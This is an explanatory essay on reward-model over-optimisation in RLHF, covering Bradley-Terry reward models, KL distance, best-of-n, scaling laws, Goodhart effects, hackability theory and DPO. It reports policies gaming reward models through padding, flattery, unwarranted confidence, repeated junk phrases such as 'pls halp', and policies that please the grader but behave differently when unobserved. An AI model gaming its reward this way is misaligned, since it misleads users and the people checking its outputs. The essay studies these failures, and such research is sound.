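# Over-optimisation of reward models in RLHF, and how repeated human feedback limits it

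## What is a reward model, and what does it mean to over-optimise it?

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model on people's judgements of its responses. People compare pairs of responses. A second network, the reward model, learns from those comparisons to predict which response a person would choose, and gives that response a higher score. Training then adjusts the language model so that its responses score higher. Over-optimisation occurs when the score keeps rising while the responses, as people would judge them, stop improving or get worse.

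RLHF became widely known with the release of ChatGPT. The RLHF Book, an online textbook by the researcher Nathan Lambert, treats it as one part of "post-training", the stages after a model has learned to predict internet text. Another part is a newer kind of reinforcement learning in which a program can verify the answer, such as a sum or code that has to pass tests. RLHF covers qualities that are hard to check that way, such as tone or whether a summary misses the point of its source, so a person or a substitute for one has to judge them.

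### The training cycle

In an early OpenAI project, *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, Stiennon and colleagues (2020) trained models to write good short summaries of Reddit posts. *Learning to summarize with human feedback*, OpenAI's own account of the project, lists four steps: train an initial summariser, collect human comparisons, fit a reward model to them, and fine-tune the summariser with reinforcement learning to get a high reward. The main models had 1.3 and 6.7 billion parameters, which is small now, but textbooks still teach these steps in the same order.

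The initial summariser was pretrained on internet text and then fine-tuned on summaries that people had written. It is the base model, or reference policy, from which reinforcement learning starts. Many writers use "base model" only for the network before any fine-tuning, but the starting point of reinforcement learning is what matters for over-optimisation. In reinforcement learning, a policy is whatever chooses the actions. For a language model, the policy is a probability distribution over possible responses to a prompt, and training changes those probabilities.

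Labellers paid hourly by OpenAI then read a post and two summaries of it, and marked on a nine-point scale how confident they were that one summary was better than the other. The project collected 64,832 of these comparisons.

To build the reward model, developers usually take a copy of the language model and add a small layer that outputs a single number for a prompt and response together. They fit that number to the comparisons with the Bradley-Terry formula, a statistical model from 1952 that turns the results of pairwise contests into scores. If the reward model gives response A the score $r_A$ and response B the score $r_B$, the predicted probability that a person prefers A is

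$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_A - r_B)}}$$

If A scores 2 and B scores 1, the gap is 1, and the model predicts that about 73% of people would pick A, because $1/(1+e^{-1}) \approx 0.73$. A gap of zero gives 50%, and a gap of 3 gives 95%. Fitting adjusts the network to assign high probability to the choices people made. The penalty for each comparison is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the labeller's actual choice. In this example, the penalty is 0.31 if the labeller picked A and 1.31 if the labeller picked B.

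The formula uses only the difference between the two responses' scores. As Lambert points out in *Reward Modeling*, adding the same constant to every score leaves every prediction unchanged, so a reward of 5 means nothing on its own. The comparisons also constrain the scores only for the kinds of response that people compared. The network will still score any other text, but those scores are extrapolations.

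Developers commonly use a reward model in one of two ways. The first is reinforcement learning, most often with an algorithm called proximal policy optimisation (PPO). The policy generates responses to a batch of prompts, the reward model scores them, and the algorithm makes the responses that scored better than expected slightly more probable, in steps small enough to keep training stable. The updated policy then generates a new batch, and the process repeats. Developers usually also reduce the score by a KL penalty, which grows as the policy moves away from the base model. The second way is best-of-n, which draws n responses from the base model, scores them, and keeps the highest-scoring one, without changing any weights.

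RLHF uses a reward model because training involves too many responses for people to score each one, although in principle the policy could learn directly from human scores. Stiennon and colleagues ran PPO for a million episodes, where one episode is one summary written and scored. That single training run scored about fifteen summaries for each human comparison in the entire project. Best-of-n can require even more scoring, and Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, took n as high as 60,000. A reward model uses a limited number of human judgements to score all these outputs. The policy therefore learns from predictions of what people would say, and nobody looks at most of the outputs on which those predictions are wrong.

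### How far a policy has moved

To talk about pushing a policy "further" one needs a measure of distance, and the usual one is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence. For a trained policy $\pi$ and a base model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ it is

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\left[\log \frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}\right]$$

To compute the KL divergence of the trained policy from the base model, we sample responses from the trained policy, divide each response's probability under that policy by its probability under the base model, and average the natural logarithms of these ratios. The result is in nats.

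If a prompt has only two possible responses and the base model gives each half the time, a policy trained to give the better one 75% of the time has a KL divergence from the base model of $0.75 \log(0.75/0.5) + 0.25 \log(0.25/0.5)$, or about 0.13 nats. A policy that always gives the better response has a divergence of log 2, or about 0.69 nats, which is the maximum in this example. The divergence can be much larger for real text. A policy that always produces a response the base model would produce once in a thousand tries has a divergence of about 6.9 nats.

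For best-of-n there is a formula that needs no measurement:

$$\mathrm{KL}_{\text{best-of-}n} \approx \log n - \frac{n-1}{n}$$

The formula gives 0.64 nats for best-of-4, 5.9 for best-of-1,000 and 10.0 for best-of-60,000. Distance grows very slowly with n, which makes sense because the response still has to be something the base model would write. Papers long quoted the formula as exact, but Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024) proved in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* that it is an upper bound. The bound can be loose, as the two-response world shows. Best-of-2 gives the better response three times in four, so the true divergence is the 0.13 nats worked out above, while the formula gives 0.19. As n grows, the true divergence never passes 0.69, but the formula's value increases without limit. The formula overestimates the divergence because the same response can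 be drawn more than once. When each possible response is very unlikely, as with a paragraph of free text, and n is moderate, repeats are rare and the formula is close.

KL divergence measures how much the distribution has changed, but not whether the change was useful. Gao and colleagues note that a policy can drift in ways unrelated to the reward, which increases KL without any benefit, and that a small, well-aimed change can alter behaviour a great deal while adding little KL. They also found that PPO needs much more KL than best-of-n to achieve the same improvement. KL therefore works for comparing runs of one method, but rather poorly for comparing different methods.

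### Two curves that part company

Three different rewards matter here. The proxy reward is the trained reward model's score, which PPO or best-of-n increases. The true reward is what the human judgements were meant to capture, such as whether a summary is good, even if the labellers sometimes got it wrong. It cannot be measured directly, and asking enough people to estimate it throughout a training run is expensive. Gao and colleagues therefore used a substitute, the gold reward, which is the score from a large reward model with 6 billion parameters. They treated this model's scores as the truth, had it label comparisons in place of people, and trained smaller reward models on those labels. The gold reward has no special authority about quality, but an experimenter can compute it for any output, as often as needed, and so see exactly where a proxy departs from it.

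When both rewards are plotted against KL divergence during optimisation, the proxy reward rises, while the gold reward rises more slowly, then flattens and falls. Over-optimisation is the stretch in which the proxy reward is still rising but the gold or true reward has stalled or is falling. How soon it begins depends partly on the size of the reward model and how much data it was trained on.

Over-optimisation is related to overfitting and often mistaken for it, but Lambert, in *Over Optimization*, distinguishes the two. An overfitted model does well on its training examples and badly on new examples of the same task. An over-optimised policy still scores well on new prompts when the reward model grades the answers, because it has become better at earning the proxy reward, which doesn't exactly match the intended goal. Testing on held-out prompts, the standard check for overfitting, will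 therefore miss over-optimisation unless something other than the reward model grades the answers.

Stiennon and colleagues observed the effect with human labellers two years before anyone measured it with a gold model. They trained a series of policies against one reward model, weakening the KL penalty each time so that the policy optimised further, and had people judge the resulting summaries. Light optimisation improved the summaries. Past some point, the labellers' ratings fell while the reward model kept predicting gains, and for the most heavily optimised policies its predictions were "anti-correlated" with what people preferred.

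The paper's appendix prints eight summaries from a policy at that far end. One summarises a post by a 28-year-old man in San Jose who wants to take up gymnastics. It begins "28yo dude stubbornly postponees start pursuing gymnastics hobby citing logistics reasons despite obvious interest???" and continues like this for several lines. The summaries of posts about a landlord who won't repair a fridge and a password left on a work computer are much the same. All eight contain the phrase "negatively effecting", a misspelling of "thought-wise", three question marks in a row, and "pls". They keep the gist of each post, and the reward model scored them very highly, but no labeller would choose them over a plain sentence.

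One detail in the same appendix hints at where some of this came from. The researchers took good reference summaries from a forum where people tell embarrassing stories and do not ask for advice, and tacked on "What should I do?" at the end. A reward model of 1.3 billion parameters, the same size as the one behind the eight summaries, scored the spoiled version higher about two times in three. About two thirds of the Reddit posts in the training set came from forums on relationships, where a closing plea for advice is often part of the story, so one can guess how the network picked up the habit. On ordinary summaries an error like this costs little. A policy under strong pressure to raise its score ends nearly every summary with some variant of "pls halp". (The larger reward model in the project got this particular test right about three times in four.)

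### Three ways to go wrong

In the summaries above, the reward model mispredicted what the labellers would prefer. Two other failures are often called over-optimisation too, and the remedies differ.

The labellers themselves can be wrong. They may be tired or short of time, they may reward a confident tone over a correct answer, or they may be unable to check the answer. Lambert gives the example of sycophancy, a model's tendency to tell users what they want to hear. After an update in April 2025, OpenAI's GPT-4o encouraged a user who claimed to feel like "both 'god' and a 'prophet'". He argues that preference data can reinforce this behaviour if it puts too much weight on being supportive. A reward model trained on such data may still predict its labellers' preferences accurately.

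Training may also produce a policy with a different goal even when the reward is right. Reinforcement learning selects for behaviour on the training prompts. A policy that aims to write good summaries and one that aims to please the grader can earn identical rewards on those prompts, yet behave differently when nobody is grading. Scoring the training prompts more accurately cannot distinguish the two policies, because both already earn the same scores.

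Showing a high-scoring output to the labellers is a rough way to tell which failure has occurred. If they dislike it, the reward model mispredicted their judgement. If they like it but would change their minds after checking it properly, the labels are wrong. If the outputs are good by any standard but the policy misbehaves somewhere else, neither the reward model nor the labellers are necessarily at fault.

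In practice, people often disagree about which output is better. On pairs of summaries from the smaller base model, Stiennon's labellers agreed with the researchers 77% of the time, and the researchers agreed with one another 73% of the time, so many pairs had no clear human preference for a reward model to predict. The lecture notes in the RLHF Book's *On “Preferences” and Preference Data* add that preferences drift during labelling, depend on how the question is framed, and can be circular, with A preferred to B, B to C and C to A. Bradley-Terry scores cannot represent a circular preference, so the reward model must get at least one of those comparisons wrong, however much data it is trained on.

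In the strict sense, over-optimisation occurs when a policy earns reward that the labellers would not have given, because the reward model mispredicts their judgements. New human judgements can correct a reward model that no longer matches the labellers, but they cannot make it more accurate than the labellers are.

### Two meanings of "online"

Much of the debate is about those new judgements as a remedy, but researchers use the word "online" in two senses. Some, including Lambert, call a training method online when the policy keeps producing new samples and learning from them, rather than learning from a fixed set of responses. PPO is online in this sense, even if an unchanging reward model scores all the samples. Others call a method online when people keep judging the current policy's outputs and the reward model keeps learning from these new labels.

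The summarisation project collected samples and labels at different times. Each PPO run generated fresh samples throughout, using a fixed reward model. Between runs, the team sent labellers large batches of summaries from a variety of policies, and trained each new reward model on all the labels collected so far. Stiennon and colleagues called this arrangement offline, referring to the labels. The same runs could also correctly be called online, referring to the samples.

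The difference is large for over-optimisation, because fresh samples carry no new information about what people want. They give the policy more chances to find a response that the old reward model overrates, and that model will overrate it every time. The process that produced the eight summaries about stubborn landlords and thwarted gymnasts had an unlimited supply of fresh samples. A labeller who had seen a few dozen such summaries midway through the run would have marked them down, and the next reward model could have learned from those ratings.

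## Why does optimisation find a reward model's errors?

A reward model can score one response in a thousand far too high and still do very well on ordinary tests. Optimisation makes such responses more likely to appear because it selects for high scores, whether the response is good or the score is wrong.

Optimisation finds a reward model's errors through two mechanisms that people often confuse. Selection on noise favours responses whose scores are too high by chance, so the real gain is smaller than the gain in score. A change of distribution happens when training moves the policy to kinds of response that nobody compared. Scores for these responses can be wrong in a consistent direction, which can turn a gain into a loss. Repeated human feedback directly addresses the change of distribution because it labels the current policy's outputs, but it helps against noise no more than any other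 extra data would.

### Selection on noise

Suppose that the proxy reward of each response is its gold reward plus a random error, which has nothing to do with quality and averages zero. If the gold reward and the error both follow normal distributions, Gao and colleagues show that the expected gold gain is a fixed fraction of the proxy gain:

$$\text{gold gain} = \text{proxy gain} \times \frac{\mathrm{Var}(\text{gold})}{\mathrm{Var}(\text{gold}) + \mathrm{Var}(\text{noise})}$$

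Var is the variance, and both gains count from the base model's average response.

If the gold reward and the reward model's error are independent and each have a variance of 1, the proxy reward has a variance of 2 and a standard deviation of about 1.41. The highest of 100 draws from a normal distribution is, on average, 2.51 standard deviations above the mean, so the best of 100 responses by proxy reward scores about 3.5 above average. Half of the proxy reward's variance comes from the gold reward, so that response's gold reward is only about 1.8 above average, and the rest of its advantage is error. The errors average about zero across all 100 responses, but choosing the highest proxy reward favours responses with large positive errors.

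With a perfect reward model, the selected response would be 2.5 better than average, so the noise reduces real quality by about 0.7. With a noise variance of 3, the proxy gain rises to 5.0 and the gold gain falls to about 1.25, so the improvement looks larger under the worse reward model.

Searching harder widens the gap between proxy and gold reward. With best-of-10,000 and equal variances, the proxy gain is about 5.4 and the gold gain about 2.7, which is still more than the 1.8 from the smaller search. The gold gain is the same fraction of the proxy gain however hard one searches, so the gold reward rises whenever the proxy does, only more slowly. Noise of this kind therefore cannot make the gold reward fall as the search gets harder.

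A reward model can have errors even when every label it learns from is correct. Gao and colleagues' gold model always marked the response with the higher gold reward as better, but the proxies still had errors because they were small networks trained on a limited number of comparisons.

*Embedded Agency* (2019), a paper on agents that are part of the world they act on, suggests that selection on noise is the easiest version of the problem to deal with, using Bayes' rule. In the example above, Bayes' rule halves every score's distance from the average. This corrects the forecast but doesn't change the choice, because the same response still has the highest score. Choosing better requires a reward model with smaller errors, or a way to tell which scores are less reliable.

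Gao and colleagues derive the formula by assuming that the gold reward is normally distributed and that the error is either normal or confined to a narrow range. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) shows that errors with heavy enough tails can make the top-scoring responses worse. The gold reward did fall in Gao and colleagues' experiments, so either the error did not fit the assumptions or something else caused the fall. They expected the main cause to be a change of distribution, but they inferred this from the shape of the curves and did not test it separately.

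### A change of distribution

Training moves the policy away from the data-collection policy, whose outputs people compared. Eventually the trained policy produces text that the data-collection policy hardly ever produced.

A hypothetical example without noise shows what can go wrong. Suppose an answer's true quality depends only on its length, rising up to 200 words and falling beyond that. The data-collection policy wrote answers of 50 to 150 words, a range in which longer is always better. The reward model is a straight line through the true quality at 50 and 150 words.

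| Length in words | Proxy reward | True reward |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 1.75 | 1.75 |
| 150 | 3.75 | 3.75 |
| 200 | 4.75 | 4.00 |
| 250 | 5.75 | 3.75 |
| 400 | 8.75 | 0.00 |

This reward model correctly ranks every pair of answers from the data-collection policy, which are 50 to 150 words long. A policy trained against it improves until its answers reach 200 words. Beyond that length, the true reward falls while the reward model's score keeps rising, and at 400 words the answers are worse than any in the original data. Collecting ten times as many comparisons of 50-to-150-word answers would not reveal the problem, but a handful of comparisons between 200-word and 300-word answers would.

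Real reward models are large networks rather than straight lines, but Gao and colleagues give much the same account of them, and also use length as the example. *How Neural Reward Models Learn Features for Policy Optimization* (2026) describes the mismatch in general terms. Developers fit a reward model to reference data, but they need it to be accurate on the responses the optimised policy comes to favour. Its average error on the reference data is a poor guide to its accuracy on those responses.

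Reinforcement learning reaches such regions by small steps that build on one another. Suppose summaries that end with a plea for help become slightly more likely. The next batch then contains more pleas, some of them stronger, and the reward model again scores the strongest ones highest. Best-of-n lacks this feedback because it always samples from the base model.

*Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) offers some direct evidence that the change of distribution does harm. Its method retrains the reward model at intervals during training, giving more weight to the original comparisons containing responses the current policy would be likely to write. It clearly beat the baseline methods on summarisation and chatbot tasks without any new human judgements. If random error were the only problem, reweighting old data toward the current policy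 should not help much. However, reweighting cannot provide information about kinds of response missing from the old data.

### Four kinds of Goodhart effect

In 1975 the economist Charles Goodhart, writing about British monetary policy, observed that a statistical regularity tends to break down once people use it for control. People now apply the term "Goodhart's law" to almost any problem with targets. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) divides the law into four effects, including the two mechanisms above.

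They call selection on noise the regressional effect, and consider it unavoidable for any inexact measure. The change of distribution is their extremal effect, in which selection pushes a system into states where the old relation between measure and goal no longer holds. This can happen because the learned relation was too simple all along, like the straight line through the answer lengths. It can also happen because the relation was right where people observed it but the world works differently elsewhere, as when a wind gauge reads too low in winds stronger than it was designed for. *Embedded Agency* compares the regressional effect to interpolation and the extremal effect to extrapolation, and says the extremal effect is harder to anticipate because behaviour can change sharply as a system scales up.

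The causal effect arises when raising the measure does not advance the goal, even though the two are correlated. Gao and colleagues again use length as the example. Informative answers tend to be both long and good, so length predicts quality, but adding words to an answer does not add information. This probably affects reinforcement learning more than best-of-n, because reinforcement learning can teach a policy to pad its answers. Best-of-n chooses among answers that the base model would write, and the longer ones still tend to be more informative.

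The adversarial effect requires another agent that deliberately manipulates the measure to serve its own goals. In a familiar story about colonial India, the authorities supposedly paid for dead cobras, and people began to breed them. Gao and colleagues thought their GPT-3-family models were too weak to manipulate a measure this way, and warned that their results might not hold for more capable models. A policy can exploit a reward model without intending to. The summaries full of "pls" came from ordinary training, which makes whatever scores well more common.

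### What policies have exploited

Length is the best-measured exploit. In *A Long Way to Go* (2023), Singhal, Xu and colleagues used PPO to train Llama models with 7 billion parameters on three sets of preference data. One was WebGPT, a set of human comparisons between long answers to questions. On WebGPT, the average answer grew from 100 to 230 tokens (a token is a word or part of one), and the average reward rose by 0.82. The team then grouped the answers by length, in bins 20 tokens wide, and compared answers in the same bin from before and after training. Within bins, the reward rose by only 0.02, so about 98% of the gain came from writing longer answers.

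The 98% figure is less reliable than it looks, because few answers from after training were as short as the ones from before. Because of this problem, the team added a run with a stronger KL penalty, where the figure was 85%. On technical questions from Stack Exchange, length accounted for only about half of the gain. The starting answers were already close to the length limit, so the policy had less room to lengthen them.

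Singhal and colleagues also replaced the reward model with a reward for answers close to a target length. On WebGPT, the resulting policy beat the starting model in 56% of comparisons, against 58% for PPO with the original reward model. The judges were language models rather than people, and they may favour long answers themselves. But that preference can't fully explain the result, because the length-only policy's answers averaged only 118 tokens.

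The WebGPT preference data leaned only slightly toward longer answers, but the reward model's scores had a correlation of 0.72 with length. When the researchers balanced the data so that longer answers no longer had an advantage, the correlation disappeared. The reward model's accuracy on unseen comparisons also fell from 61.5% to 52.6%, barely better than chance, because the original model had mostly learned to judge quality by length.

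Other exploits follow the same pattern, in which a mild tendency in the data becomes a strong one in the scores. In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) studied length, list formatting, jargon, flattery and vagueness. They had a language model rewrite answers to exaggerate one feature while keeping the rest unchanged, and asked three people to judge each of 100 pairs per feature. They then scored the pairs with four reward models of 2 to 27 billion parameters and had three commercial chatbots judge them. The models' choices differed from the human majority's in 39.4% of cases. The reward models differed from the majority more than 50% of the time on jargon and vagueness, but only about 15% of the time on lists, which people also liked. Across the five features, the correlation between having more of a feature and being chosen was +0.36 for the reward models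 and −0.12 for people.

Some of a reward model's errors come from its training data. In a sample of 2,500 comparisons, when only one of the two answers used jargon, labellers picked that answer 54.4% of the time. This slight lean is harmless as a description of what those labellers chose, but a reward model that treats jargon as a sign of quality will keep giving higher scores for more of it, well past the point where readers lose patience.

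A policy can also exploit a reward model by sounding confident, and this still works on recent reward models. Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026), in *One Bias After Another*, tested five, including the one at the top of RewardBench 2, a standard leaderboard. All five scored wrong answers higher when they were stated flatly than when they began with "I'm not entirely sure". When the hedge was put before the correct answer instead, accuracy dropped by 22.6% on average. Training on such scores rewards a policy for not expressing doubt.

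Fein and colleagues also found flattery in reward models, in the narrow sense of agreeing with the user. They took questions that a reward model could answer correctly when nobody suggested an answer, then added a user who proposed a wrong one. The reward models favoured the user's wrong answer in 24% to 63% of cases.

Developers do correct these errors, but they sometimes overcorrect. The oldest reward model in the study favoured long answers. Several newer ones, whose developers had curated the data to remove this bias, had the opposite error and could score a short wrong answer above a long correct one. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) argues that correcting for one feature can also shift optimisation pressure onto features correlated with it, and that flattery and expressed confidence are the most likely to replace length. Researchers were still building tests for the old errors in September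 2026. One of the tests in *BiasReducer* (2026) consists of pairs in which people preferred the answer that was shorter and had no more formatting than the other.

The most extreme cases are repeated phrases, as in the eight summaries in Stiennon's appendix, and meaningless text. Zhang, Huo and colleagues (2026) report in *Fooling Reward Models with Gibberish* that the leading model on RewardBench 2 can score gibberish above reference answers by GPT-5. They deliberately searched for such text, so the result shows that these errors exist, but not that an ordinary training run would find them, since it starts from a policy that writes sensible prose.

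### Can a proxy be safe to optimise?

In *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022) call a proxy reward hackable if it and the true reward rank some pair of policies in opposite orders. If no such pair exists, raising the proxy reward can never lower the true reward.

In one example, a robot can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth 1 to the owner. A proxy that counts only the attic is hackable because it ranks cleaning the attic (1 point) above cleaning the other two rooms (0 points), which are worth 2 to the owner. A proxy that counts only the attic and the bedroom is safe if the robot follows a fixed plan. It sometimes gives equal scores to plans of unequal value, but it never ranks a worse plan above a better one.

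That safety disappears once the robot can act at random. Say one robot always cleans just the attic, and another always cleans the kitchen and also cleans the attic nine times in ten. The proxy reward is 1 for the first robot and 0.9 for the second, but the owner gets 1 from the first and 1.9 from the second. If the second robot always cleaned the attic, the two would tie on the proxy, which is harmless, but the small drop in that probability makes the proxy rank the worse robot higher.

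The main theorem makes this general. It assumes an environment with finitely many states and actions, which covers text up to a maximum length, and a set of policies with some "volume", meaning that one can nudge every probability a little in any direction without leaving the set. On such a set, a proxy is unhackable only if it ranks all the policies exactly as the true reward does, leaving aside rewards that are the same for every policy. It doesn't help to consider only policies that the proxy rates highly. Nor would it help to consider only policies close to the current one, because a small neighbourhood has volume too. (A single network cannot actually reach every policy in a neighbourhood, since it has far fewer parameters than there are probabilities to set, and for sets without volume the paper has only partial answers.)

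Anyone who relies on local accuracy therefore has to argue that the wrong rankings near the current policy are minor, or that training is unlikely to run into them, because hacking there can't be ruled out. The theorem is compatible with both arguments. It shows that a badly ranked pair of policies exists, but not how much true reward is at stake or whether any training run would move from the better policy to the worse one. Skalse and colleagues acknowledge this and call their definition "arguably too strict", partly because it also counts excellent policies that the proxy underrates and that no optimiser would find, such as a dishwashing robot that solves climate change. They still conclude that learned rewards "cannot be safely optimized", which is a stronger claim than the one they proved.

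*Correlated Proxies* (2024) also objects to the definition and proposes a milder one. Under this definition, a proxy must correlate with the true reward on the base model's behaviour, and hacking occurs when optimising the proxy leaves the policy with a lower true reward than the base model had. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) applies this definition to a proxy that human feedback corrects during training, and proves that its method prevents such hacking. This is encouraging for retrained reward models, but the guarantee is weak, because a policy could reach a high true reward and then lose nine tenths of its gain over the base model without counting as hacking.

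Skalse and colleagues compare one fixed proxy with the true reward. In iterated RLHF, the proxy changes from round to round, so ranking two policies wrongly does damage only if training moves the policy from the better one toward the worse one before new labels correct the ranking. The theorem gives no information about which happens first.

*Generalisation of RLHF under Reward Shift and Clipped KL Regularisation* (2026) works with amounts of reward instead of rankings. It shows that the difference between a policy's average proxy reward and its average true reward is at most the reward model's error on its training distribution, multiplied by a factor that grows as the policy moves away from that distribution. It assumes that the policy gives only responses that had some chance of appearing in the training data. This assumption is easy to satisfy because language models give almost any text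 some probability, but when that probability is tiny, the factor can be enormous.

Suppose a reward model is exactly right on 999 responses in 1,000 and overrates the remaining one by 10 points. It misranks at most about 0.2% of random pairs, which would be an exceptionally good result on any benchmark. Its root-mean-square error on the training distribution is about 0.32. If the policy learns to give only the overrated kind of response, the distance factor, also a root mean square, is about 32. Multiplying the two gives 10, the amount by which the policy's reward is inflated. This shift requires a KL divergence of 6.9 nats, less than Gao and colleagues reached in their largest best-of-n experiment.

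Best-of-n has the same problem as it draws more samples. The chance of drawing at least one response of the faulty kind is about 10% in 100 draws and about 63% in 1,000, and a response with 10 undeserved points will usually win. *Privacy Without Regret* (2026) cites an earlier result that, for a reward model with typical error ε, the true reward lost by best-of-n can grow roughly as ε√n, however good the reward model looks on average.

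A bound of this kind gives only a maximum, because the policy could also move a long way into regions where the reward model happens to be right. But training favours outputs that the reward model scores highly, so it would reinforce an output that gets 10 undeserved points.

The bound supports retraining more strongly than the other theoretical result does. If people label the current policy's outputs and developers refit the reward model to those labels, the distance factor returns to 1 and grows again only as the policy moves away from the one that produced those outputs. The error on the new training distribution must still be small, and a modest batch of labels may not be enough to ensure that. A fault that affects one response in 1,000 has about a 61% chance of being absent from a batch of 500 labelled responses.

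## How much optimisation can a fixed reward model take?

Stiennon and colleagues saw human ratings fall as they optimised their summariser harder, but they needed another round of human judgements for every point on that curve. Gao and colleagues replaced the human raters with a gold model, so they could measure quality as often as they liked and fit formulas to the results. Most later work on how much one can optimise against a fixed reward model starts from those formulas.

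The policies, proxies and gold model all belonged to OpenAI's GPT-3 family. A policy with 1.2 billion parameters answered ordinary instructions, and the gold model compared pairs of its answers to produce 100,000 synthetic comparisons. The researchers held back a tenth for testing and trained proxies of 3 million to 3 billion parameters on the rest. They then optimised the policy against each proxy, with best-of-n and with PPO, and tracked the gold reward. They set the base model's average reward to zero and scaled the gold reward to have a variance of 1.

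One prompt in the paper's appendix is the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?", with answers scored by a proxy of 12 million parameters. The highest-scoring of 10 answers is a sponge, with a proxy reward of 0.23 and a gold reward of 0.48. The highest-scoring of 100 is a muddled answer about a tornado, with a proxy reward of 0.90 but a gold reward of −0.34. The highest-scoring of 30,000 is a pothole, which the gold model rates slightly above the sponge. The gold model's own ratings can be odd, and results for single prompts are noisy, so the smooth curves appear only in averages over many prompts.

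### Two formulas

The formulas use d, the square root of the KL divergence, because for small changes KL grows with the square of the change. Take the earlier example with two equally likely responses. Raising the better one's probability from 50% to 62.5% costs about 0.03 nats, and raising it twice as far, to 75%, costs about 0.13, roughly four times as much. Taking the square root makes d grow more or less in step with the change itself. The gold reward R then follows

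$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d) = d\,(a - b\,d) \qquad\qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d\,(a - b\log d)$$

Here *a* sets how fast the gold reward rises at first, and *b* sets how fast the gains erode. Their values depend on the method and the reward model. Gao and colleagues suggest that selection on noise lowers *a*, and that the change of distribution produces most of *b*.

The team found both formulas by trial and error rather than deriving them from a theory. The RL formula can't be right very close to the start, where it implies an infinitely steep rise. But the team chose the best-of-n formula after seeing data only up to n = 1,000 (about 6 nats), and it then correctly predicted the curve up to n = 60,000 (about 10 nats).

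Each curve peaks where its slope is zero. For best-of-n, the slope is a − 2bd, so the peak is at d = a/(2b) and the gain there is a²/(4b). For RL, the slope is a − b log d − b, so the peak is at log d = a/b − 1 and the gain there is b times the value of d at the peak.

The following table uses a = 1 and b = 0.25 for best-of-n. These values are illustrative and do not come from the experiments.

| KL in nats | Approximate n | d | Gold gain |
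|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 | 1 | 0.75 |
| 4 | 147 | 2 | 1.00 |
| 9 | 22,000 | 3 | 0.75 |
| 16 | 24 million | 4 | 0.00 |

The peak is at 4 nats, or about best-of-147. Drawing 22,000 samples gives answers no better than drawing 6, although the proxy reward will be much higher. If a better reward model halves b to 0.125, the peak moves to 16 nats and the gain there doubles to 2. Reaching that peak would take about 24 million samples per prompt, so in practice nobody using best-of-n would see the decline.

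In RL the position of the peak is even more sensitive. If a/b is 3, the peak comes at about 55 nats, and reducing b by a tenth moves it to about 106. A slightly better reward model therefore allows much more training. But a small error in estimating b causes a large error in the estimated stopping point, so the formula is less useful without a gold model to check against.

### What moves the peak

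Gao and colleagues varied the size of the reward model while keeping the policy and the data the same. For best-of-n, a and b both changed smoothly, roughly with the logarithm of the number of parameters. For RL, the same value of a fitted every size, and only b fell as the reward model grew. So in RL, a larger reward model lets the gold reward keep rising for longer, but doesn't noticeably increase the gains from the first steps of training.

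More data also helped, but only above a threshold of about 2,000 comparisons. Below it, reward models of every size did little better than guessing, and optimising against them achieved little. Training four times on the same 2,000 comparisons made no difference to the gold reward, whereas training once on 8,000 different comparisons improved it substantially. Above the threshold, every reward model improved with more data, and the larger ones generally improved faster.

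The size of the policy had little effect on over-optimisation. A policy with 6 billion parameters started from a higher gold reward than one with 1.2 billion and gained less from optimisation, but gold reward peaked at almost the same KL for both, and the gap between proxy and gold reward was also almost the same. The larger policy did not exploit the reward model's errors any sooner, though the comparison covers only two sizes, both small by present standards.

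Plotting gold reward against proxy reward instead of KL also makes best-of-n and PPO look more alike. PPO starts with a larger gap between the two rewards but reaches a higher peak gold reward. These PPO runs had no KL penalty. In a separate experiment, adding one acted much like stopping early.

These results come from one set of instructions and one family of models, though the curves on WebGPT looked similar. Using one family is a real weakness because a GPT-3 proxy and a GPT-3 gold model may make some of the same errors. Those errors would not show up in the gold reward, so people might have noticed the decline before the gold reward showed it.

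### Other ways of training on preferences

Many developers now skip the separate reward model. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains the policy directly on the comparisons, raising the probability of the preferred response relative to the other one. In a sense, DPO still trains a reward model, because it scores each response by how much more likely the policy is to produce it than the base model is, and fits those scores to the comparisons.

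Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, also found the hump with DPO and two variants, IPO and SLiC, which use different loss functions. They trained models of 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters on the Reddit summarisation data, with seven strengths of KL constraint, and GPT-4 judged how often the models' summaries beat those in the dataset. For all three methods, loosening the constraint first raised the win rate and then lowered it. Many of the loosely constrained runs did best after a quarter of one pass through the data, then got worse. The 1-billion-parameter model declined almost at once, while the largest model trained with IPO showed little or no decline.

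Gao's RL formula fits these win rates well, with half the error of a quadratic in KL. But a quadratic in d, the form of Gao's best-of-n formula, fits about as well as the RL formula. So the rise and fall is a robust finding, but these data aren't enough to tell which formula describes it, and I would not read much into the logarithm in the RL formula.

The standard account of over-optimisation, in which the policy moves towards responses that the reward model misjudges, needs some adjusting for DPO. In these experiments the policy learned from a fixed set of responses, and nothing scored its own samples. Rafailov and colleagues attribute the problem to the fact that many different policies can fit the same comparisons equally well. Suppose a prompt has three possible responses, the base model gives the first two equal probability, and the data contain one vote for the first over the second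 and one vote for the second over the first. Any policy that keeps the first two equally likely fits these votes as well as possible, even if it gives almost all of its probability to the third response, which nobody has judged.

They also found almost no relation between how accurately a DPO policy's implicit scores predicted preferences and how good its summaries were. This matters for separate reward models too, because developers usually choose them by their accuracy on held-out comparisons. Gao and colleagues had weak evidence that two reward models with the same held-out error would withstand optimisation equally well, but *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (Raychev, Lile and Rafailov, 2026) gives reason to doubt this.

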